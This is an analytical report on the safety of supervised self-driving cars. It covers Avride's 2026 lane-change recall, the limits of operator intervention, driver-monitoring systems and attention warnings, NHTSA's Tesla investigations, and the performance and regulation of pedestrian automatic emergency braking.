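On 19 August, Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles. In its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride wrote that an operator supervises the cars whenever they are on public roads, but that the cars could veer, merge or change lanes without yielding to a vehicle alongside. The software could do this "with high confidence" and with little warning, leaving the operator in the driver's seat "inadequate time to intervene effectively".

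A rough calculation makes Avride's explanation plausible. In 12-foot lanes, a car and a van side by side are about five and a half feet apart. If the car makes a smooth four-second lane change, it touches the van after about two seconds. The car takes roughly one second to drift the first foot, so an operator who reacts to that drift has about a second left to steer back.

Avride noted that the danger existed whether or not the turn signal was on. The signal shows the operator that the car is going to change lanes, but not that it has overlooked a van. An operator who saw the signal and knew a van was alongside could have taken over before the car moved if the signal had been flashing for long enough, but the recall report gives no times.

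The explanation also covers only sideways movements. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13621* (2026) describes a car travelling at 17 mph that scraped a stationary dumpster at the side of the road. At that speed, an operator with a clear view from 100 feet away would have had four seconds to react. But it is hard to tell from the driver's seat, until the last moment, whether a car will pass a few inches clear of an object or hit it, and that may have been the difficulty here. This is a guess, and inattention would explain the crash equally well. The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes With Safety Drivers* reported that Avride did not want to say whether its operators could have prevented the crashes.

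According to the recall report, Avride corrected the lane-change fault before NHTSA opened its investigation. It released three software updates between 5 January and 26 March, and had finished installing them by 27 April. The updates restricted the car's sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. A further update, released in July, warns the operator of a potential collision during a sideways movement. Avride had installed it on 60% of the fleet by 8 August, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026) gave 31 August as the date for finishing the updates on all the cars.

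The warning could save the operator the time it takes to realize that the car is making a mistake. But if it depends on the same detection software that overlooked the van, it may fail to sound when she needs it. The recall report does not specify whether the warning is independent of that software. Even a reliable warning has to sound early enough for the operator to respond. With only a second between a visible drift and contact, blocking the lane change is a much better remedy.

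The federal documents also give different crash counts. NHTSA's notice lists 18 report numbers, but three are versions of the same report, on the pickup door, so the list covers 16 crashes. According to Avride's recall report, NHTSA cited 21 incidents, reported between December 2025 and April 2026, when it opened the investigation, and requested information about "the 21 incidents" on 26 June. NHTSA may have added five cases by then, but neither document explains the difference.

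### Did the operators try to intervene?

Press reports suggested that Avride's operators rarely tried to intervene. The Next Web's *Uber’s robotaxi partner crashed 16 times in four months* stated that the safety monitor attempted to do so in only one of the 16 crashes. Jones (2026), in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, wrote more cautiously that only one instance "noted" an attempt, but neither claim appears in NHTSA's notice.

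The claim probably comes from Avride's own crash reports. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13625* (2026) describes a tow truck in Austin that stopped abruptly in front of an Avride car as both moved off from a traffic light. The safety driver braked, but the car still hit the truck at 4 mph. Avride's narratives for at least ten of the other 15 crashes don't mention what the operator did. A typical one, copied by Platform Aeronaut, describes a lane change into a heavy truck at 7 mph and includes nothing about the operator except that one was in the vehicle. An operator might have grabbed the wheel half a second before impact without Avride mentioning it. The reports support Jones's wording, but The Next Web treated the missing information as a finding that the operators did nothing.

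NHTSA selected the 16 crashes while investigating the software's competence, so it had little reason to include any that happened after the operator had taken over. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14142* (2026) covers a crash outside the 16, a collision in Austin in which the operator had switched off the automation and begun to reverse away from a crosswalk.

Even if we knew everything the operators did in each crash, we still could not calculate their catch probability, because the crash reports leave out successful interventions. Suppose Avride's operators failed to prevent 16 crashes caused by software errors. If they had prevented another 16, their catch probability would be 50%. If they had prevented 144, it would be 90%, and if they had prevented 1,584, it would be 99%. The crash reports would be the same in all three cases. The number of failures is also uncertain, because some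 of the 16 crashes may not have been caused by software errors.

Avride has some of the missing data. According to its recall report, it reviewed "disengagement data and near-miss records", which it has not published. Those records alone would not show how many takeovers were necessary, because an operator may take over when the car was about to brake anyway. To count the necessary ones, Avride would have to simulate what the car would have done each time if the operator had not intervened.

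Operators across the industry often take over shortly before a crash. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, presented NHTSA's analysis of 1,437 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. All involved cars or other light vehicles whose ADS had been on in the 30 seconds before the crash. Based on her yearly percentages, somebody deliberately switched off the ADS before impact in about 22% of the crashes with a safety driver aboard. The data does not show whether they were trying to prevent the crash.

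### Better software and weaker supervision

If anyone knew the software's failure rate, *e*, and the probability that the supervisor catches a failure, *c*, the rate of uncaught failures would be *e* × (1 − *c*). Very different combinations of software and supervisor can have the same rate.

| Software failures | Share caught by the supervisor | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 miles | 99.9% | One per million miles |
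| One per 100,000 miles | 90% | One per million miles |
| One per million miles | None | One per million miles |

Between the top two rows, the software becomes 100 times better, but the road gets no safer. The supervisor in the middle row is still valuable, because without her there would be ten times as many uncaught failures. But a company that cites better software as evidence of safer testing also has to show that its supervisors still catch nearly as large a share of the errors.

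In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) treated the driver and the software as one system whose failure rate includes the product of the software's failure rate and the supervisor's. Like Bainbridge, they argued that better software can make a supervisor's job harder. They wanted companies to show that the supervisor is alert and responds in time, that she can manage the failure once she takes over, and that the software fails in ways a person can realistically catch. Avride would have difficulty showing the last of these for its lane changes.

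The formula leaves out the harm that supervisors cause. A driver who brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind, and one who swerves may hit somebody else. In ten crashes in Espeland's data, an ADS vehicle with a safety driver aboard sideswiped another vehicle travelling in the same direction. In eight of them, somebody had deliberately switched off the ADS first. Some of these drivers may have taken over too late to avoid a crash, and others may have caused it. The formula also counts a scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian as one uncaught failure each, so it can't compare two fleets whose errors differ in severity.

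A single catch probability also hides the difference between errors that develop slowly and those that leave little time to react. Suppose that a car makes 1,000 errors, of which 900 develop slowly and 100 suddenly. An attentive supervisor catches 99.9% of the slow ones but only 20% of the sudden ones. About 81 errors get through, and 80 of them are sudden. Making her more attentive to the slow errors could prevent only about one of the 81.

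Now suppose that engineers eliminate all 900 slow errors, perhaps because supervisors caught so many that the engineers had plenty of data to learn from. The software's failure rate falls by 90%, but the number of uncaught errors falls only from 81 to 80. The supervisor now catches 20% of errors instead of 92%, although she is as attentive and quick as before.

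## Driver monitoring and attention warnings

A supervisor who is looking at a phone has almost no chance of catching an error that lasts a few seconds. A driver monitoring system uses sensors to estimate whether the driver is attentive, and warns a driver who seems inattentive. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no car on the market can tell what a driver is thinking, so every system has to infer attention from the driver's hands, head or eyes.

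### What the sensors measure

| Signal | What it measures | What it misses | Common causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | Where the driver is looking | A hand that rests too lightly on the wheel |
| Hand contact | Touch on the wheel's rim | Where the driver is looking | Thick gloves |
| Head pose | Which way the face points | Eyes lowered while the head stays still | Checking a mirror or blind spot |
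| Gaze | Which way the eyes point | A mind that is elsewhere | Sunglasses, low sun, a glance at the speedometer |
| Eyelid closure | How long and how often the eyes are shut | Distraction in a driver who is wide awake | Squinting or looking down |

Torque sensing is the crudest of these methods. Mueller and colleagues studied Tesla drivers when Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, relied on it. In about half the alerts, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it hard enough to register.

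Gaze is the closest measure of whether a supervisor is paying attention. But even a perfect gaze tracker would not have warned the 21 drivers in Volvo's test-track experiments who hit an object while looking straight at it.

Cameras also produce false alarms, though perhaps fewer than drivers think. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 US owners of Subarus in which an infrared camera watches the driver even when no automation is on. Of the drivers who had received an alert when they felt they weren't distracted, 52% said they had been changing lanes. But 37% said they had been looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls, which is what the camera is supposed to catch. Drowsiness alerts seem less accurate, since 81% of the drivers who had received one said it had happened when they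 weren't drowsy.

Even so, 87% of the owners drove with the system on most or all of the time. Only 1.7% of the people Subaru invited completed the survey, so those who did may be unusually tolerant.

Subaru reduces false alarms by turning off distraction warnings while the turn signal is on. The car may also warn the driver sooner if it detects an obstacle ahead. A determined driver can defeat any monitoring system.

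### From a flashing icon to a lockout

Most systems start with a mild warning and escalate, because a sudden loud alarm is annoying and might startle the driver into swerving. The first warning is usually an icon or message on a display, which is of little use to a driver looking elsewhere. A sound or vibration comes next and can reach her wherever she is looking. If she still doesn't respond, some cars slow to a crawl or a stop, usually while staying in their lane, and some call for help. The last step is a lockout, which prevents the driver from switching the automation back on for a set time or the rest of the trip.

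In the Autopilot version that Mueller and colleagues studied, the first warning was silent. A small grey icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen, and a blue light flashed. If the driver did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot. When drivers let the warnings continue past the silent stage, that stage had lasted 13 seconds on average. At 65 mph, a car covers nearly a quarter of a mile in that time.

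IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) sets a stricter standard. For the top rating, the car must give two kinds of warning at once, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds of the driver looking away and letting go of the wheel. It must add a third kind or begin to slow down within 20 seconds. Within 35 seconds, it must start an emergency slowdown, call for help, and block the driver from using partial automation for the rest of the trip.

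These times suit a driver on a motorway who has fallen asleep, collapsed or decided to ignore the road, but they are much too long for an encounter with a pedestrian.

### What a warning could have done at Tempe

Vasquez's last look down began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it. The car could have stopped in time if she had applied the brakes fully at least 1.1 seconds before impact. The table shows how much time different warnings would have left her.

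| Warning sounds after | Time left before impact | Time left to start braking and still stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds looking away | 3 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| 3.5 seconds (the EU limit at that speed) | 2.5 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 1 second | None |
| 10 seconds (the IIHS limit for top marks) | No warning before impact | None |

Even the three-second warning would have left little margin. The quicker supervisor in the earlier time-budget example needed 2.4 seconds to reach full braking. At Tempe, she would have braked half a second too late to stop in time, and would have hit Herzberg at roughly 27 mph instead of 39. A driver who braked on seeing Herzberg, without waiting to judge what the car would do, would have braked a second sooner and could have stopped.

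Earlier warnings might have helped more than the final one, because any of them might have persuaded Vasquez to put the phone away. Seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, so a system with a three-second limit would have sounded about six times before the final warning. If the system had also notified a manager, Uber could have ended the drive.

Shortening the limit can trigger warnings when people are driving properly, because drivers sometimes need to look away from the road ahead for a couple of seconds, for example to check a blind spot. If this happens often, they may start to ignore the system.

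### The IIHS ratings

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Only one of the 14 systems tested, Lexus's Teammate, was rated "acceptable". Two were "marginal" and 11 were "poor". Seven systems didn't give two kinds of warning within 15 seconds. Teammate began its warnings after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16.

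The overall rating is a poor guide to how well a system monitors the driver because it also covers other safety features. A car can lose up to 30 points for weak driver monitoring, but up to 50 for letting people use the automation with the seat belt undone or automatic emergency braking switched off. Ford's two systems had the best monitoring scores, yet both rated poor overall, largely because they did badly on those safety features. General Motors' Super Cruise rated poor for monitoring but marginal overall. By the published weights, Nissan's hands-free system missed a marginal rating by one point.

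At least one system did well in each category, as IIHS president David Harkey pointed out, and some fixes might need only a software update. Much of the weakness therefore came from particular carmakers' choices rather than from limits of the technology.

The ratings are also out of date. In January 2026, IIHS still listed the original 14 systems, including two from Tesla with software that predates the company's December 2023 recall. A good rating means that the car responds to inattention as IIHS thinks it should, but it is not evidence that its drivers crash less. IIHS (2024) reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so a system that makes drivers less attentive may have no safety benefit to offset the harm.

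### How drivers adapt to the warnings

Drivers tend to become less attentive as they get used to driver assistance, even in cars that remind them to pay attention. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with the Pilot Assist system. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

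A later study followed 29 Volvo drivers for four weeks each. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than off. One group that drove after Volvo had improved the attention reminders was still distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system. By then the researchers had also started recruiting people who drove a lot on highways, so this result doesn't show that the new reminders failed.

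Mueller and colleagues studied the warnings most closely. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used driver assistance and recorded them for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts.

| Per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that stopped at the first, silent stage | 262 | 331 | Up 26% (15% to 38%) |
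| Alerts that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 | Down 64% (23% to 83%) |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it did something unpleasant. By the fourth week, they responded faster to the first alert, but they triggered it more often and spent more of the time around it looking away or doing something else. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week and 43% in the fourth.

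It is unclear whether that made them safer. Multiplying the number of first-stage alerts by their average length gives about 15 minutes of alerts per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth. The drivers went from a few long lapses to many short ones. A long lapse is more dangerous than a short one, but a pedestrian can step out during either.

The sample was small and included only two women, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. There was also no comparison group, so the drivers might have become even less attentive without alerts. The clearest result is that people learn to do whatever stops the warning. Autopilot required a nudge of the wheel, and drivers responded with one in two-thirds of cases. A camera system that monitors whether drivers are watching the road might teach a more useful habit, but drivers could still look away until just before the time limit.

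Lockouts may be less unpopular than carmakers fear. Fleet Management Weekly (2022) reported on an IIHS survey in which a slim majority of Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had been locked out found it irritating. But after the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents agreed that they would feel safer with them.

Carmakers can also encourage attention by leaving the driver something to do. Some cars let the driver adjust the steering without switching off the automation, which IIHS calls cooperative steering. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports that, in a survey of 1,260 owners, people with such cars were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel in stressful situations. The real effect could be smaller, because owners may not act as they said they would and the groups drove different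 makes of car.

Newer systems may do better than those in these studies. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) cautions that most research used the earliest Level 2 systems, sometimes with drivers who were new to the cars, and that carmakers have since refined both the automation and the monitoring.

### Talking to the driver

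Some researchers are trying to keep drivers alert before they need a warning. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 people in a Level 3 prototype during a monotonous 50-minute drive on a closed test track. Near the end of the drive, a voice assistant built on a large language model talked to 25 of them for two minutes, asking questions such as what they could see around them. The other 15 had no conversation. The researchers concluded from video, interviews and the drivers' own sleepiness ratings that the assistant helped people stay alert.

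In an earlier simulator study by Mahajan and colleagues, which Cockram and colleagues summarise, drivers who heard recorded messages every three minutes during a half-hour drive were less sleepy than those who heard none, and had no microsleeps. In a follow-up, drivers with the voice assistant were 39% more likely to take over successfully.

Both experiments addressed passive fatigue, which talking may well reduce. They are weaker evidence about Level 2 drivers and safety drivers, who have to notice errors without being asked to take over. A two-minute chat also can't show whether the effect would last a whole shift, or whether drivers would tire of the assistant after a month.

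Vibration could inform drivers without adding to what they must watch or listen to. In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) had people play the phone game Fruit Ninja in a simulated Level 4 car, where some of them felt vibrations that signaled events on the road. Those who felt the vibrations answered more questions about the traffic correctly but looked up at the road less often. That is a good result in a Level 4 car, but looking up less could be dangerous for someone supervising the car, because the car can only send a vibration about something it has detected.

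### The Autopilot recall

The weakness of torque sensing was well known before regulators acted on it. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. By early 2020, all of them except Tesla had replied.

NHTSA opened its main Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles or equipment at emergency scenes. By the time it upgraded the case in June 2022, it had identified 16. On average, a driver could have seen the scene eight seconds before impact. The agency had detailed data for 11 of the crashes, and in nine of them Autopilot gave the driver no attention alert before the final minute, if it gave one at all. The drivers were apparently meeting the monitoring system's requirements right up to the crash.

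In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. It didn't accept NHTSA's analysis, but agreed that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver used Autopilot away from controlled-access highways, and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

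NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which it had enough detail, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. This was usually long enough for an attentive driver to respond, so the problem was mostly inattention rather than lack of time. A 2019 Autopilot crash in Florida killed a pedestrian, Naibel Benavides, and later led to a jury verdict against Tesla.

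The same month, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the updated software had continued to crash, and the agency later cited 20 cases. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The inquiry was still open in 2025.

A crash after the update doesn't prove that the update failed, since no warning system would prevent every crash. To find out whether the update reduced crashes, NHTSA would need the crash rate per mile of Autopilot use before and after the recall, adjusted for changes in where and how people used it, and only Tesla has that data.

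### Tesla's supervised self-driving

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system. Tesla now monitors FSD drivers mainly with a cabin camera and decides how strict the monitoring is. In December 2025, Musk said the latest version would let drivers text in some traffic conditions, although most US states ban texting while driving.

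The inquiry most relevant to pedestrians began in October 2024. In November 2023, a 2021 Model Y using FSD had hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona when the sun was low. NHTSA grouped this crash with three others in glare, fog or dust, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a report by the website CarComplaints.com.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. It covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The pedestrian's death is the only fatality. Press accounts differ on how many of the other crashes caused injuries. Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026) counts two, and a later report counts one.

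FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either didn't detect the problem or didn't warn the driver until just before impact. According to Jalopnik, Tesla updated this function after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. Because Tesla's data has gaps, NHTSA suspects there were more such crashes than the company has identified.

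Low sun is particularly bad for a supervised car because it can blind the forward cameras and the driver at the same time. It can also make it harder for the cabin camera to detect where the driver is looking.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, including one about an internal document called "Radar saves us", with answers due by 12 August. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of reporting by Electrek, the inquiry also covers a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the warning about poor camera visibility from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that is right, the warning became a silent visual cue, the kind a driver is most likely to miss.

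A separate inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns FSD cars that broke traffic laws. It initially covered 2.88 million vehicles and 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reposted report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (新华社). In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. It is as hard for a driver to judge whether the car will brake for a red light as for a pedestrian.

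### What the rules require

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it, including those in the EU. If the driver looks away from the road, the car has at most five seconds to tell her to look back. If she doesn't respond, the car must escalate its warnings and eventually bring itself to a stop. Drivers who are disengaged repeatedly or for long periods lose access to the system until they restart the car.

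A separate EU rule on distraction applies whether or not any automation is on. Since July 2024, new models have needed a system that warns drivers who look away for too long, and since July 2026 every new car has needed one. The system must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h (31 mph) and after six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The longer limit applies on the slower streets where pedestrians are most common, and a car at 30 mph travels about 260 feet in six seconds.

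Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but carmakers compete for its stars. Its 2026 protocol gives more weight to driver monitoring and rewards cars that detect phone use, drowsiness and signs of impairment. It tests for single glances away from the road lasting three to four seconds, and for repeated short glances that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. The second test closes part of the gap that Mueller's drivers exploited. Vasquez looked down for 34% of her drive, or just over 10 seconds in every 30 on average, so a system built to pass this test would probably have warned her many times, even when no single glance was long.

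The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring in cars with Level 2 systems. In 2021, Congress told NHTSA to write a rule requiring technology that detects impaired drivers, but the agency missed its November 2024 deadline. For inattention, NHTSA relies mainly on seeking recalls once it has evidence of a defect, which in practice has meant waiting for crashes. There is also no federal rule on how companies must monitor their safety drivers, so an American operator could still record them on video that nobody watches, as Uber did in 2018.

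## Safeguards that do not depend on one person's attention

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can protect a pedestrian while the driver is looking at a phone because, unlike an attention warning, it does not rely on the driver to brake. A company can add protection by limiting where and how fast its cars drive, or by putting a second employee aboard. Uber had stopped using both the Volvo's AEB and the second employee before the Tempe crash.

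### Two systems on one set of brakes

An independent AEB system has its own sensors and processor, and uses them only to measure how far away an object is and how quickly the gap is closing. It has no route to follow and doesn't need to plan several seconds ahead, so an error that disrupts the ADS, such as repeatedly changing an object's label, may not affect it.

But the two systems can give conflicting commands. Suppose that the ADS has started to steer around a pedestrian when the AEB system brakes hard. Braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. If *b* is the braking force, *s* the sideways force and *m* the most the tyres can deliver, all measured in g, then

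*b*² + *s*² ≤ *m*².

On a road where *m* is 0.9 g, a car braking at 0.8 g has about 0.4 g left for steering. If the swerve needs 0.6 g, the car will run wide and may hit the person it was steering around.

Engineers therefore have to give the brake controller a rule for which command takes priority. The simplest rule is to apply whichever command calls for harder braking. The car then fails to brake for a pedestrian only if both systems miss her, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either. If each system brakes needlessly once every 10,000 miles, the car does so about once every 5,000 miles.

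Engineers could instead let the ADS cancel the AEB system's command when the ADS has a better plan. That would prevent many false alarms from braking the car, but an ADS that had misjudged where a pedestrian was heading would also cancel the command that could have corrected its mistake. A compromise is to stop the ADS from cancelling the AEB system's command, but have the AEB system wait until almost the last moment, when a properly working ADS would already have acted.

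Waiting to brake until a pedestrian is in the car's path works better at low speeds. To stop in time with hard braking at 0.9 g, a car must start braking about 0.6 seconds before impact at 25 mph and 1.1 seconds before impact at 45 mph. A pedestrian crossing at 3 mph covers about three feet in the shorter time and five feet in the longer one. Half the width of a car is about three feet, so if the middle of the car would hit her, she is already in its path when the AEB system must brake at 25 mph. At 45 mph she is still about two feet outside the path and might stop, so the system must either brake hard for someone who isn't in the way or risk braking too late.

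### How well pedestrian AEB works

Pedestrian AEB has improved a lot at night but is still unreliable in some cars. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the US motoring organisation AAA drove four models at 25 mph, with low beams on, towards an adult dummy crossing an unlit road. In 2019, older versions of the same models had hit the dummy at full speed in every run. The new ones avoided it in 12 of 20 runs.

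| Car | Night runs without a collision | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | None |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | Hit the dummy at 9 mph |
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | One hit at 11 mph, two at full speed with no warning |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | Three hits at 7 to 22 mph, one at full speed with no warning |

The Accord avoided the dummy in all five daytime runs, so its problem was darkness. AAA then dressed the dummy in the reflective shirt and trousers that road workers wear. At night, the Accord hit it at full speed in every run without braking or warning, while the Camry still avoided it every time. The Camry's results suggest that only some designs fail this way.

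These are small samples from one scenario at a low speed. The test drivers also lifted off the accelerator within half a second of the collision warning, which a distracted driver might not do. Lifting off probably helped the Tesla most. AAA's measurements imply that it had already slowed to about 19 mph when its AEB system applied the brakes, and it stopped only 10 to 18 inches from the dummy in its successful runs.

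Tests by other organisations also found weaknesses in the dark. When IIHS first rated pedestrian AEB at night, in 2022, only four of 23 vehicles earned its top mark. IIHS president David Harkey said the institute asked NHTSA to regulate night performance after finding that existing systems did poorly (Carrier Management, 2024). Euro NCAP also tests at night, but mostly under street lights, which make pedestrians much easier for cameras to detect, as Driving Vision News notes. A good Euro NCAP rating is therefore weaker evidence of performance on unlit roads.

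Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used crash records to compare cars with and without pedestrian AEB in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022). Cars with it had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. She found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lights, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

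Other estimates vary widely. In 2018, the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, found that Subarus with AEB had 35% fewer insurance claims of the kind that pedestrian injuries usually produce. In 2025, PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA, put the reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users at 9%. These studies counted different crashes in different cars, so they don't give a single figure, but all the reductions are far smaller than AEB could theoretically achieve. Anctil, Charlebois and colleagues at Transport Canada cite an estimate that AEB could help with 80% of rear-end, pedestrian and cyclist crashes if it always stopped the car.

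### The US standard for AEB

A U.S. standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, would require much better performance. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) requires pedestrian AEB to operate at any speed between about 6 and 45 mph. To pass the track tests, a car must not touch the dummy.

| Test | Top test speed | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
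| Adult walks across from the right | 37 mph | Day and dark |
| Adult jogs across from the left | 37 mph | Day |
| Child walks out from behind parked cars | 31 mph | Day |
| Adult stands in the lane, facing away | 34 mph | Day and dark |
| Adult walks along the lane, away from the car | 40 mph | Day and dark |

None of these tests covers Herzberg's crossing. She came from the left, at night, on a road lit by street lamps, in front of a car doing about 44 mph. The standard's two lighting conditions are full daylight and near-total darkness. A car that passes in both will probably perform well enough in intermediate light, but NHTSA won't test that. It also won't test in rain or fog, or with the car driving towards a low sun.

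Only two tests check for false alarms. The car must drive over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, both at 50 mph, without braking noticeably. Real roads produce many more kinds of false alarm. Truckers have complained of AEB systems that brake for the shadows of overpasses, and NHTSA is investigating 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked when nothing was in the way, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine.

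FMVSS 127 generally bars carmakers from giving drivers a way to switch AEB off, but it allows them to let AEB deactivate when another system on the vehicle would interfere with it. Uber and Volvo gave interference as a reason for disabling the Volvo's AEB at Tempe. The exception seems broad enough to cover interference from an ADS, so the standard may not guarantee that test cars keep AEB as an independent backstop.

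The compliance date is 1 September 2029, or a year later for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back two years. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reported the delay as final. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary government tests, 2025 models had problems at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

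Carmakers have fought the standard since it came out. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The group calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. Its main objection is to the requirement that cars avoid hitting vehicles ahead at up to 62 mph (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*), which has little to do with pedestrians.

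According to Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*, one of the five vehicles that NHTSA tested in 2023 passed every scenario, and the other four each failed at least two. "Impossible" is therefore too strong a word for the pedestrian tests. Teledyne FLIR sells thermal cameras, so it gains if people think ordinary sensors aren't good enough.

NHTSA has estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. If that is right, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths over the time the affected cars are on the road, minus any that carmakers prevent by complying early. Pressure on carmakers from safety ratings will also come later, because NHTSA postponed adding pedestrian AEB to its five-star ratings until the 2027 model year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*.

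### When two barriers fail together

If an ADS and a separate AEB system each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of encounters happen in the dark, where each system misses 9.1% of pedestrians, and that each misses only 0.1% in the light. Each still misses one in 100 overall. But in the dark, about 0.8% of pedestrians are missed by both systems, even if their misses there are independent. Over all encounters, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 1,200. Adding the second system therefore cuts misses by a factor of 12 instead of 100, and nearly all the remaining misses happen in the dark.

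More generally, if the two systems have the same miss rate as each other in any given conditions, and that rate averages *q*, both miss with probability

*q*² + the variance of the miss rate across conditions.

Two systems that struggle in the same conditions therefore protect less than their averages suggest.

A shared sensor has a similar effect. If a share *β* of each system's misses comes from a fault in a camera that both use, and the rest are independent, both miss with probability

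*βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]².

| Assumption | Both systems miss |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 in 10,000 |
| Most misses happen in the dark, as above | About 1 in 1,200 |
| A shared camera causes a tenth of misses | About 1 in 925 |
| A shared camera causes half of misses | About 1 in 200 |
| The systems always miss the same people | 1 in 100 |

AAA's tests of an Accord show the effect, though in only a few runs. The car hit the dummy in none of five runs by day and three of five by night, or 30% overall. If a car had two such systems and they missed independently, both would miss in 9% of runs. But all the misses came at night, so both would miss in at least 36% of night runs, or 18% of all runs. When the dummy wore reflective clothing at night, a second system like the first would not have helped.

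Having separate teams write the software doesn't guarantee that their programs will fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write programs to the same specification without consulting each other. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. A better way to reduce shared failures is to use sensors with different weaknesses, such as lidar for one system and cameras for the other. A company can also keep its cars out of conditions in which every safeguard is weak.

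### Safe stops and operating limits

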